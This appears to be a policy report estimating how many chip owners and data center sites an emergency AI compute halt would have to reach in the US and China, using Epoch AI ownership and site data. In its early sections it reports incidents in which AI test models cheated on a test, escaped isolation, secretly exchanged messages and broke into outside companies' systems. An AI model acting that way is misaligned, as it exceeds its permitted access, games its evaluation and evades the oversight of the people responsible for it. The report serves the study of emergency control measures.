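# How many actors an emergency compute halt must reach in China and the United States

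## What is an emergency compute halt, and who would have to act?

In an emergency compute halt, a government orders, or the companies involved agree to, a rapid stop to the work of large clusters of AI chips because they think an AI system poses an immediate, grave danger. "Compute" means computing capacity. Nobody can stop all of these chips from one place. Companies and public bodies own them, house them and rent them to one another, and someone at each organization would have to end the running jobs, cut the network or turn off the power. The number of these decision-makers in the United States and China directly affects whether a halt could work in time.

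### Chips, clusters and data centers

An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic that AI models do in large quantities. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known. Google designs its own chip, the TPU, and Amazon has one called Trainium. The largest models need far more capacity than one chip offers, so engineers connect thousands of chips into a cluster that works on a single job.

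Clusters are housed in data centers. The research organization Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of the largest sites, counts a group of nearby buildings (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart) as one AI data center if they run AI hardware and share a hardware owner or facility operator. The buildings may or may not be networked together, so one data center may hold one cluster or several.

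Chips are used both to train a model and to serve it. In training, a large cluster adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, often over weeks or months. Serving means running the finished model for its users. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, that serving takes far less compute than training. The sites that could run a dangerous system are therefore more numerous, smaller and less visible than the sites that could have trained it. A halt to training has to reach fewer places than a halt that must keep a finished model from running anywhere.

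This report uses two measures of size, H100-equivalents and IT power. An H100-equivalent (H100e) is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, measured in peak 8-bit operations per second. Epoch AI gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which is about 2.3 times as fast on this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. IT power is the electrical capacity for the computing hardware alone, in megawatts (MW). Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent.

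The two measures can rank sites differently. In Epoch AI's figures of November 30, 2026, Amazon's New Carlisle site had more power than the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas (1,037 MW against 824 MW) but less compute (818,000 H100e against 1.02 million), because the chips at Abilene do more operations per watt. The largest known site by both measures was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1,246 MW and about 1.48 million H100e.

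### The holders

The hyperscalers are the five largest US owners of computing capacity: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. They run their own models and products on their chips, and most also rent chips to other companies through their clouds.

AI labs develop the leading models. Some are part of a hyperscaler, as Google DeepMind is. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. In early 2026, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. xAI, now SpaceXAI, was the only independent lab that owned most of the compute it used. A lab can therefore be one of the world's largest users of AI chips but barely appear on a list of their owners.

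Neoclouds are younger, smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. CoreWeave, the largest, had about 850 MW of active data center capacity around the end of 2025. Nebius, Nscale and Lambda are also large, and Epoch AI estimates there are at least dozens more. Converted crypto miners are companies that built sites to mine cryptocurrency, which requires a lot of cheap electricity, and now use those sites for AI or lease them to companies that do.

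State bodies hold chips too. The US national laboratories, for example, run large GPU clusters for science. The "China" category in Epoch AI's ownership data covers purchases by companies in mainland China and does not imply that the government owns the chips.

### How a halt differs from a pause and from switching off one model

Much of the writing on stopping AI concerns slower measures than an emergency halt. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mainly discusses a lasting, coordinated halt and covers emergencies in an appendix. The appendix argues that authorities may need to be able to quickly shut down a data center that is running a rogue autonomous AI or that an attacker is using for a large cyberattack. The first tool it lists is finding the hardware the system runs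 on, for instance through its IP address. It also lists measures to limit spread, such as identity checks on cloud customers, and fail-safes in stock markets and power grids.

Barnett and colleagues consider shutting down the system technically fairly straightforward as long as it stays inside data centers. They are unsure that anyone could stop it once copies run widely on personal computers. The remaining ideas, turning off parts of the electrical grid or using weapons that disable electronics over a wide area, are drastic. An emergency compute halt fits the easier case because it can stop large clusters but cannot recall copies that have already left them.

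A negotiated long-term pause has a different purpose from an emergency halt. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the task as preventing machine superintelligence for decades, which would mean stopping nearly all AI research and development. For lasting restrictions, Barnett and colleagues list chip tracking, data center inspections, surveillance of chip factories and bans on some research. Diplomats, inspectors and chipmakers would need years to put these in place, whereas an emergency halt depends on people who can already stop the machines. An emergency halt could still lead to a long-term pause. In a plan that Barnett and colleagues call Last-minute Wake-up, governments first deal with an acute emergency and then build a global system to monitor compute.

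The US government has already caused a company to switch off AI models, which is a much smaller act than halting compute. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic on June 12, 2026 to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A news report that Perez cites gives the company's deadline as 90 minutes. Access returned in stages, and the last restrictions ended on July 1. The order involved only one department and one company, and it covered access to the models, not the chips that ran them.

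### When would anyone call a halt?

The danger behind a halt would most likely be loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, July 2025) uses this term for cases where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic consequences. The report found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to such an event or which warning signs matter most, and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends escalation protocols, regular exercises, better tracking of compute, and rapid, flexible containment measures. As long as no threshold exists, every owner asked to stop has to judge for itself whether the emergency is real.

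An emergency halt would also have to last until the threat is removed. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts responses to a hostile AI system into three classes of severity. Denying the system compute falls in the middle one, above monitoring and targeted isolation and below shutting down power and other critical infrastructure. The framework then separates containment, which stops the incident, from neutralization, which removes the threat. Lifting containment too early would let the incident resume. Owners would therefore have to keep their chips idle throughout neutralization, while their customers wait, and an owner who agreed to stop on the first day might not agree to continue into a second week.

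### Why the question became practical in 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their test environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were trying to cheat on the test, according to *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), published on July 21, the day OpenAI disclosed its role. OpenAI gave a fuller account a month later in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An unreleased research model did most of the damage. Many copies of it were running at once with reduced safeguards. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to exchange messages, shared their discoveries and searched other companies' machines for answers.

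OpenAI was slow to stop the test runs, even though it alone controlled the model throughout. One of its teams saw signs of the messages and the internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not learn how significant those signs were. The agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on July 11. Perez notes that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI's own alert came on July 19, eight days after the break-in, and the company began to stop the test runs only after that. It later quarantined the model's weights and delayed some of its most advanced training. It is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

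Like OpenAI, Anthropic had incidents of its own. It reviewed its tests and found three since April in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside companies, according to the Office of Representative Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages*. Members of Congress proposed "kill switch" legislation that summer, and the idea became central to public debate in September. Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* that there is no single switch, though people in that debate often imagine one, because a strong AI system runs across many computers.

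Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable, but that doing the same globally would be almost impossible. Vermeer thinks local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far. The events of July support this, since Hugging Face and OpenAI each ended their part of the trouble with their own means. A halt across many companies would be for a worse case, in which copies of an AI run on several owners' chips or nobody knows whose chips they are on.

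### Why the number of actors matters

The party that can carry out a shutdown may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, call this party the intervention owner. Whoever orders a stop has to work out where the incident originates, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, how to contact them, and how to verify the result. If there are many intervention owners, officials must repeat most of this work, identifying and reaching each one, convincing or compelling it, and checking that its machines have stopped.

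Each step can fail. In Colgan and colleagues' ladder of responses, shutting down a facility depends on a data center operator who may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised by the AI system. A court order could compel an unwilling operator, but it takes time. The campaign group ControlAI, in *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, warns that a developer who notices a serious problem in another company's system might need hours, days or longer to reach the right people and persuade them. This estimate is a judgment rather than a measurement, but it does not look exaggerated after the events of July.

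Unwillingness is especially important because a company that stops loses revenue and falls behind its rivals, and it loses the most if they keep running. Vermeer told Hall that incentives work against using a kill switch even when one is trivial to build.

The more owners a halt must reach, the less likely it is that all of them will comply. If each owner independently had a 95 percent chance of complying in time, the chance that all of them would comply is about 77 percent for five owners and 36 percent for twenty. Real decisions would not be independent. Owners would look at the same evidence and at one another, and a credible government demand could lead most of them to comply together, so the true odds might be much better. A halt may also succeed despite some refusals. A small neocloud that keeps running is a lesser problem than a hyperscaler that does, but a single refusal by the owner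 of a very large cluster could leave enough compute running to defeat the purpose.

### What the number depends on

This report covers only compute inside the United States and China. US hyperscalers also build data centers abroad, and Chinese companies can rent cloud capacity outside China. Epoch AI's database includes large sites in Malaysia, for example. Even a complete halt in the two countries would leave those sites running.

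The number of actors in the two countries depends on how large a cluster must be for the halt to cover it. A high threshold would cover mostly very large companies, while a lower one would add neoclouds, converted miners and ordinary businesses that own chips. Advances in distributed training, which splits one training job among separate sites, could push the threshold down. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that such advances could let developers build a catastrophically dangerous model on clusters each small enough to escape monitoring.

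The number of actors also depends on which layer of control one counts. At Abilene, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI, the tenant, runs its models on them. The facility operator, which runs a site's building, power and cooling, can be a third company. Any of the three might be able to stop the work, or might resist stopping it. Epoch AI notes that the arrangement between a lab and its cloud provider at a given site is often secret, so outsiders often cannot tell who is involved.

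Government authority can greatly reduce the number of actors who must decide on a halt. If officials can issue one order that binds every owner, a few people make the decision and the owners only carry it out. Without that power, each owner decides for itself. It is doubtful that officials in the United States have it. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the electricity to a runaway AI system quickly.

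## Which clusters would a halt have to reach, and how are their owners counted?

Training a new frontier model takes tens of thousands of connected chips, while a single large server can run a finished one. A count of owners therefore needs a stated minimum cluster size. It also needs data on who owns AI chips, and most of these data are estimates.

### How large a cluster does training take?

Developers and regulators measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations its chips perform. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes two thresholds that governments have used. The EU AI Act sets extra requirements for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The US AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that the government has since withdrawn, used 10^26 to identify "controlled models".

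The higher number is a good test case because many leading models fall below it. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

At its peak, one H100 performs about 10^15 16-bit operations per second. Chips in a real run spend much of their time waiting for data, so a common assumption is 40 percent of the peak, or 4 × 10^14 operations per second. In a day of 86,400 seconds, one chip then completes about 3.5 × 10^19 operations. Dividing 10^26 by this number gives about 2.9 million chip-days, which a developer can spread over more chips or more days:

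| H100 chips | Time for 10^25 operations | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |
| 30,000 | 10 days | 96 days |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 3,000 | 96 days | 2.6 years |

The threshold also depends on how long the halt lasts. A cluster would need more than 200,000 H100s to complete a run of 10^26 operations in two weeks, but only about 32,000 to complete it in 90 days. These figures assume that the run starts from scratch. Someone who moved a saved copy of a nearly finished run to another site could complete it there with far fewer chips.

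As far as Epoch AI knows, most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. In that format, the run would take about 1.5 million chip-days, or 15 days on 100,000 chips.

The calculation covers one successful run on well-connected chips, but labs also run many experiments before they commit to a large run. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, halving research compute with the same labor slows progress by about 27 percent. Many experiments fit on clusters well below 30,000 chips, so a long pause would have to reach those clusters too, though a halt of a few weeks probably would not.

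Reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, also complicates the threshold. Anthropic says its figures include this stage. But chips spend much of it generating answers, at less than 40 percent efficiency, so the same number of operations takes more chip-days. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much more capable without a new round of pretraining, the first and usually largest stage. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites Kaplan's data, in which Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A developer who already has a strong pretrained model could therefore make a more dangerous one with less compute than the table suggests.

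Weak networking increases the number of chip-days the run needs, because chips spread over several buildings with slow links would spend more time waiting for data. If utilization fell to 20 percent, the run would need 5.8 million chip-days, and 30,000 chips would take more than six months to finish it.

### Is 10^26 the right size to worry about?

Anthropic has recommended since June that rules for large developers start at a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a line at 10^26 alone could miss quite capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. A cluster of 10,000 H100s can complete a run of 10^25 operations in one month. A legal threshold determines which models the rules cover, and setting it low has few drawbacks.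 However, lowering a halt threshold, which determines which machines must stop, adds owners whom officials have to reach within hours.

Some observers thought the disclosure weakened any control based on compute. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) argued that many proposed international agreements assume governments can monitor every cluster large enough to matter. If frontier models need less compute than outsiders thought, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner.

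Vladimir Nesov, a commentator who estimates the size of AI models, replied that the answer depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models, and Nesov thinks the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and the newest algorithms are three times as efficient, matching it today would still take about 10^26 operations. Nesov guesses that Anthropic trained the smaller Claude Opus 4 models on the equivalent of about 25,000 H100s. By the arithmetic above, a cluster of that size would need 116 days to perform 10^26 operations.

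These are one commentator's guesses, but they suggest that training a model as capable as the best public ones of mid-2026 takes about 10^26 FLOP. A threshold of 100,000 H100e then covers clusters that could train such a model in about a month, and a threshold of 30,000 H100e covers those that would need about three months. Both thresholds will become too high as algorithms improve.

They also limit how many clusters there can be. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the world's AI chips at more than 15 million H100e in January. Divided evenly, 15 million H100e would make 150 clusters of 100,000 or 500 clusters of 30,000. The real numbers of clusters were certainly lower, because many chips are in much larger or much smaller clusters. A halt to training therefore has to reach at most a few hundred places worldwide, and far fewer owners,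 since large owners have many sites each.

### How little hardware a finished model needs

Running a finished model takes a tiny fraction of this. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a server the size of a tall cabinet, contains 72 GPUs with about 14 terabytes of memory in total. Weights stored in 8-bit form take one byte each, so even a model with ten trillion weights would fit, with some space left for its working memory. Epoch AI estimates that about 100,000 GPUs of this generation equal 250,000 H100e, so one server equals about 180 H100e. It draws roughly 150 kilowatts. A site of 100,000 H100e could hold more than 500 such servers.

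One server can run many conversations or agents at once, but far fewer than a whole data center can. How low the threshold must go depends on what the halt is for. If officials want to deny a rogue system the capacity to run thousands of agents, stopping the large sites may achieve most of that. If they want no copy to run anywhere, the threshold falls to a few hundred H100e. The halt would then also have to reach universities, hospitals, banks and small cloud companies, and no one has a list of everyone who owns a cluster that size.

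Organizations other than the AI labs also have large amounts of suitable hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the best-resourced frontier developers, including the labs inside Google and Meta, together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest does ordinary commercial work. Google and Meta, for example, use AI chips to choose which content and advertisements people see. An order to stop frontier training would leave these chips running, but an order to stop every cluster that could run a copied model would have to include them. Their owners would then lose revenue from products unrelated to the emergency.

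### Two measures of how concentrated ownership is

Even with a fixed threshold, a simple count of owners can mislead because it gives a company with 30 percent of the compute the same weight as one with 1 percent. Two other measures account for size.

The minimum owner count for a share s is the smallest number of owners who together hold at least that share of the total. Adding up the owners' shares from largest to smallest until the sum reaches s gives this count. The effective number of owners is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. Competition authorities use the same sum, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, to judge how concentrated a market is. If ten owners have equal shares, the effective number is ten. The more unequal the shares, the further the effective number falls below the actual number.

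Suppose six owners hold 30, 25, 20, 10, 10 and 5 percent of the compute. The three largest hold 75 percent together, so the minimum owner count for 75 percent is three. The squared shares sum to 0.215, which gives an effective number of about 4.7. If the owners with 25 and 20 percent merge, the new company and the owner with 30 percent hold 75 percent together, so the minimum count drops to two. The sum of squares rises to 0.315, and the effective number falls to about 3.2.

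The minimum owner count is easier to use in an emergency because it corresponds to a list of companies to call. But a very small change in shares can alter the count. If the owner with 20 percent had 19, and one of the owners with 10 percent had 11, reaching 75 percent would take four owners instead of three. The count also depends on the chosen share. In the same example, reaching 90 percent takes five owners before the merger and four after it. Since estimates of real shares are often wrong by several points, a single count is less informative than counts for several values of s.

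The effective number changes more smoothly but hardly responds to small owners. Splitting the last 5 percent in the example equally among fifty small companies would raise the number of owners from six to 55, but the effective number only from 4.65 to 4.70. This is reasonable for a halt to training, since none of the fifty could train much. But if the halt has to stop a running model, reaching those fifty companies could be most of the work.

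Neither measure shows whether the remaining compute is harmless. Five percent of 15 million H100e is 750,000. In one cluster, that much compute could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about four days, but it could not support such a run if it were spread over hundreds of small sites. A halt therefore needs a threshold for cluster size as well as a share of total compute.

### How Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips

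Most companies do not publish how many AI chips they have. The best public figures come from Epoch AI. It uses mainly revenue reports and average prices to estimate how many chips of each type Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered, then divides those chips among the owners.

Nvidia's chips make up most of the total, and Epoch AI uses a few public clues to estimate who owns them. Nvidia has repeatedly disclosed that its largest cloud customers account for around half of its data center revenue. Financial analysts have estimated how this half splits between individual companies, and Epoch AI checks the results against what those companies spend on equipment. This involves some judgment. For 2025, Epoch AI raised Meta's share of Nvidia's data center revenue from 11 to about 13 percent because the lower figure looked implausible given how fast Meta's total investment had grown.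 It then converts revenue into chips. Large buyers pay about 5 to 10 percent less for their servers, so each of their dollars buys about 3 to 6 percent more chips than the average dollar.

CoreWeave is easier to estimate because it reports its power capacity every quarter. It disclosed 250,000 GPUs and 360 MW at the end of 2024. From the chips and power it added that year, Epoch AI derived an IT power of 1,472 watts per H100. Applying similar figures for newer chips to the 850 MW CoreWeave had a year later, and adding chips waiting for installation, gives about 852,000 H100e. The 90 percent range is narrow, from 811,000 to 866,000. As a check, the chips already running should have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, and CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion.

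Other figures are much less certain. Meta's share of AMD's main AI chips in 2025, for example, could be anywhere from 30 to 60 percent. The ranges for different companies also depend on one another. If Nvidia sold more chips than estimated, all of its customers own more than estimated, but their order may not change. Two companies with overlapping ranges can therefore still have a fairly clear ranking. This makes the minimum owner count more reliable, because it depends on shares rather than absolute numbers.

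The ownership data have four gaps that affect a count for a halt.

- **Unlisted owners.** Roughly a quarter of Nvidia's compute belongs to companies that are not broken out. Neoclouds may own most of it, but nobody has published a full list. A minimum owner count for 90 percent would therefore be partly a guess.
- **Location.** The data do not show which of an owner's chips are abroad. Oracle, for example, had a site with about 84,000 H100e in Batam, Indonesia, in May 2026.
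- **Smuggled chips.** Epoch AI estimates that buyers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in violation of US export controls. It keeps them in a separate category. Its central estimate for all official Nvidia compute in China since 2022 is 400,000 H100e, so the smuggled chips may outnumber the legal ones, and their owners are unknown.
- **Time.** Sellers record a chip as sold when they deliver it, often to a company that assembles servers, and weeks or months can pass before it runs in a data center.

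The figures also go out of date quickly. The main ownership estimates run to the end of 2025, and in the third quarter of 2026 alone, the chip company Broadcom shipped Google-designed TPUs totaling 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. One could assign every TPU to Google until 2025, but no longer, because Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth for itself.

### How Epoch AI estimates what is at each site

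Epoch AI finds data centers through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. In satellite images, an AI data center looks much like a warehouse, but it has rows of cooling fans and backup generators, with an electrical substation nearby. Permits add details. Companies in the United States usually need an air quality permit for diesel generators, and the application often names the facility's owner and the number of planned buildings.

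Analysts can make a first estimate of power from the cooling equipment, because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. They count the cooling units, estimate each one's capacity from its type, size and fans, and divide the total by a factor for heat that does not come from the computers. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building stated almost exactly the same capacity.

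The power estimate is more reliable when the number and type of chips are known. Usually they are not, so Epoch AI infers the most likely chip from the owner and the date, divides the site's power by the power each chip needs, and converts the result into H100e. The inference about chip types uses the ownership data, and the ownership estimate for xAI uses the site data, so agreement between the two datasets is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

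Power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. A site estimated at 100 MW probably has between 71 and 140 MW, so a site near a threshold can easily be misclassified. Errors are larger when analysts misidentify the cooling equipment. An early calculation for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin gave 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size, because analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Having several sources helps a lot. Six separate estimates of total power for each building at Abilene ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and the final figure was 147 MW.

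The method works in China too, though permits help less there. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and company documents to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They estimate that it has up to 286 MW of IT power for AI, about 30 percent of what Colossus 2 had in early November. Its computing capacity is about 7 percent of Colossus 2's because Huawei's chips do less computation per watt.

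The share of the world's AI compute that the site data cover has grown from about 26 percent in early 2026 to nearly half. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, gives 27 percent for July, when the database had more than 60 sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44 percent across 86 sites on September 16. The estimate for December 3 was 46 percent, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. That range implies that between 21 and 70 percent of the world's AI compute is at sites the database does not list. Part of the growth came from researchers adding existing sites, so a longer list of owners in the database does not prove that the number of owners has risen.

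Small sites are the largest gap in the data. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) generally includes a US site only if it will reach about 100 MW of IT power when complete, with a lower threshold abroad. A cluster of 30,000 H100s needs only about 44 MW. With the newer chips at Abilene, 100 MW supports about 124,000 H100e. A site that could complete a run of 10^26 operations in a month can therefore be too small for the database. The database also omits most sites that opened before 2024. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips, but they are hard to assess even when their location is known because they have no visible fans on the outside.

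### Why a site threshold and an owner threshold give different lists

A threshold can apply to each site or to all the chips one owner has. The choice changes who is on the list, because some companies concentrate their chips and others spread them out. The table combines Epoch AI's ownership estimates with its site data. Google's total covers only 13 tracked US sites, so its real total is higher.

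| Owner | Date | Total (H100e) | Largest tracked site (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | End of May 2026 | At least 1.6 million | 310,000 |
| CoreWeave | End of 2025 | 852,000 | 40,000 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | End of 2025 | 550,000 | 280,000 |
| Tesla | September 2025 | 120,000 | None |

A threshold of 100,000 H100e per owner includes all four companies, but the same threshold per site excludes CoreWeave and Tesla. CoreWeave was probably the world's sixth-largest owner of Nvidia compute at the time, but its largest tracked site held less than 5 percent of its chips. The rest were at sites the database did not include.

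Raising the site threshold to 400,000 H100e would have removed Google from the list at the end of May 2026. None of its tracked sites was that large, although together they had more than twice the compute of the largest single site in the world. SpaceXAI had far less compute in total but would have been on the list because Colossus 2 alone had about 560,000 H100e.

For a halt to training, the site threshold is more relevant, because a training run needs chips that can exchange data quickly. If distributed training starts to work well across distant sites, the owner's total becomes the better guide. The site threshold may also include sites whose chips are divided among several customers and never work on one job. For a halt to a running model, an owner threshold is safer, because a company with twenty medium-sized sites can run as many copies as a company with one enormous site.

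The owner list shows officials how many companies have to agree to a halt, and the site list shows how many places someone has to check afterwards. Google could stop all 13 of its sites with one decision, but an inspector who wanted to confirm the halt in person would have to visit every one.

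## How many owners hold the largest clusters in the United States?

At least six companies each own a US data center with 500,000 H100e or more: SpaceXAI, Oracle, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google. Lowering the threshold to 100,000 H100e adds at least two owners. These counts use site data from November 2026. Data on all the chips each company owns, wherever they are, give nearly the same names in a different order. The ownership data also show how much compute would keep running if a halt reached only the best-known companies.

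### The companies with the most chips

The five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Chipmakers had sold 20.2 million H100e in total by then, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, a copy of Epoch AI's text on the growth of large sites. The table shows Epoch AI's estimate for each hyperscaler, as reported in Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), and adds two companies from Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which merged with SpaceX in early 2026.

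| Owner | H100e at the end of 2025 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5 million | 25% |
| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 million | 17% |
| Amazon | About 2.5 million | 12% |
| Meta | About 2.25 million | 11% |
| Oracle | Just over 1 million | 5% |
| CoreWeave | 852,000 | 4% |
| SpaceXAI | About 550,000 | 3% |

Google leads because of the chips it designs itself, its TPUs, which account for almost 4 million of its 5 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million for the TPUs, and gives none for any other hyperscaler holding. If all other estimates are right, this interval puts Google's share of the world total between 21 and 27 percent, and Google would be the largest owner even at the low end.

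The figures for Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle depend mainly on how Nvidia's sales divide among its customers. Analysts at Bloomberg and at the research firm Omdia separately estimated that Microsoft bought about twice as much from Nvidia as Meta did in 2024. The split for 2025 involves more extrapolation. Epoch AI assigns Microsoft 21 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue for that year and Oracle 7 to 8 percent. It gives Amazon and Google the same share, about 9 percent each, for lack of better evidence, though it mostly rules out 5 percent or less for either and considers 15 percent unlikely. Amazon and Meta are only about 250,000 H100e apart, so their order could easily be wrong.

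Oracle's figure is the least certain of the five. The only outside estimate for 2024 is Omdia's, of 125,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. For 2025, Epoch AI relies on Oracle's capital spending, which was about $35 billion in the four quarters to November, roughly half of what Meta spent that year. Epoch AI's estimate implies that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. That is consistent with the roughly 250,000 H100e at Abilene by September, since Oracle could plausibly have sent half of its new chips to its largest project, but a somewhat higher or lower total would also fit.

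The data leave out the AI chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. Epoch AI notes that Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, though both companies produce far fewer than Google or Amazon. Counting these chips would raise the hyperscalers' share a little.

Epoch AI also assigns chips to companies without strict legal criteria. For instance, outside investors own part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI assigns all of it to SpaceXAI. This works for counting decision-makers as long as the investors have no say in daily operations. An investor with the right to veto a shutdown would be another decision-maker, but the ownership data don't cover such rights.

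### How many owners make up most of the compute?

Google, Microsoft and Amazon together had about 11 million H100e, or 54 percent of the world total, so it takes at least three owners to reach 50 percent. This result is fairly safe, because the three could own 900,000 fewer H100e than estimated and still have half of the total. It also holds if Meta owns more than Amazon.

Five owners are enough to reach 70 percent of the total, but by a very small margin. The rounded figures in the table give the five hyperscalers 14.25 million H100e, and 70 percent of the total is 14.14 million. Epoch AI's own estimates differ by more than this margin. Its newsletter put the same five companies' share at about two-thirds, in which case CoreWeave would be needed as a sixth.

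Nobody can calculate exactly how many owners it takes to reach 90 percent. The seven companies in the table own about 77 percent, so the rest would have to include another 2.5 million H100e from owners that Epoch AI does not list separately. If none of these owns more than SpaceXAI did, at least five more are needed, which makes twelve in total. The real number is probably much higher. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If so, all 15 would add at most 4 percentage points, so 22 companies would still own less than 82 percent.

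The effective number of owners is about eight. Even if the whole unlisted remainder belonged to companies as large as SpaceXAI was, the number would fall only to about 7.7.

Three owners hold half of the world's compute, but stopping that half would achieve little in an emergency. About 9 million H100e would keep running, enough for dozens of very large clusters. A halt would have to cover a larger share, and the ownership data are weakest at that level.

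These figures are shares of world compute, because the ownership data do not separate chips in the United States from chips abroad. Chinese customers own just over 5 percent of the world total, and excluding them raises the hyperscalers' share to about 75 percent. The hyperscalers have many foreign sites, but so do the owners of the remaining quarter. For a voluntary halt, the world shares are a reasonable guide, since a company's management can stop its US and foreign sites with one decision.

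### The largest sites

A different company owns each of the five largest known AI data centers, according to Epoch AI's figures of November 30, 2026. The sixth row of the table uses slightly earlier November figures. The last column lists other US sites that had reached 100,000 H100e, mostly by early June.

| Owner | Largest US site | H100e | Other large US sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,475,000 | Colossus 1 |
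| Oracle | Stargate Abilene, Texas | 1,019,000 | None by June |
| Amazon | New Carlisle, Indiana | 818,000 | Madison Mega Site, Ridgeland |
| Meta | Prometheus, Ohio | 770,000 | Temple, Aiken, Los Lunas |
| Microsoft | Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 769,000 | Fairwater Wisconsin, Goodyear, Project Osmium |
| Google | Pryor (North), Oklahoma | 637,000 | Columbus, New Albany, Omaha, Lincoln, The Dalles |

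Google is missing from the top five because it spreads its chips over many medium-sized sites. But its Pryor site has doubled since mid-May, so Google now has at least one site comparable in size to the others.

SpaceXAI, by contrast, has more than 80 percent of its known capacity in one cluster, Colossus 2 in Memphis. The rest is at Colossus 1, also in Memphis, and in a small Atlanta cluster of 12,448 older Nvidia chips, according to Globaia (2026), a copy of Epoch AI's site data from September 4.

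Any one of the six sites in the table could train a frontier model quickly. If all the chips at each site worked as a single cluster, Colossus 2 would complete an 8-bit run of 10^26 operations in about a day, and Pryor would take less than two and a half days. A halt to training therefore fails if one of the six owners refuses and starts such a run, no matter how much of the total compute the other five have stopped.

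### The count at each threshold

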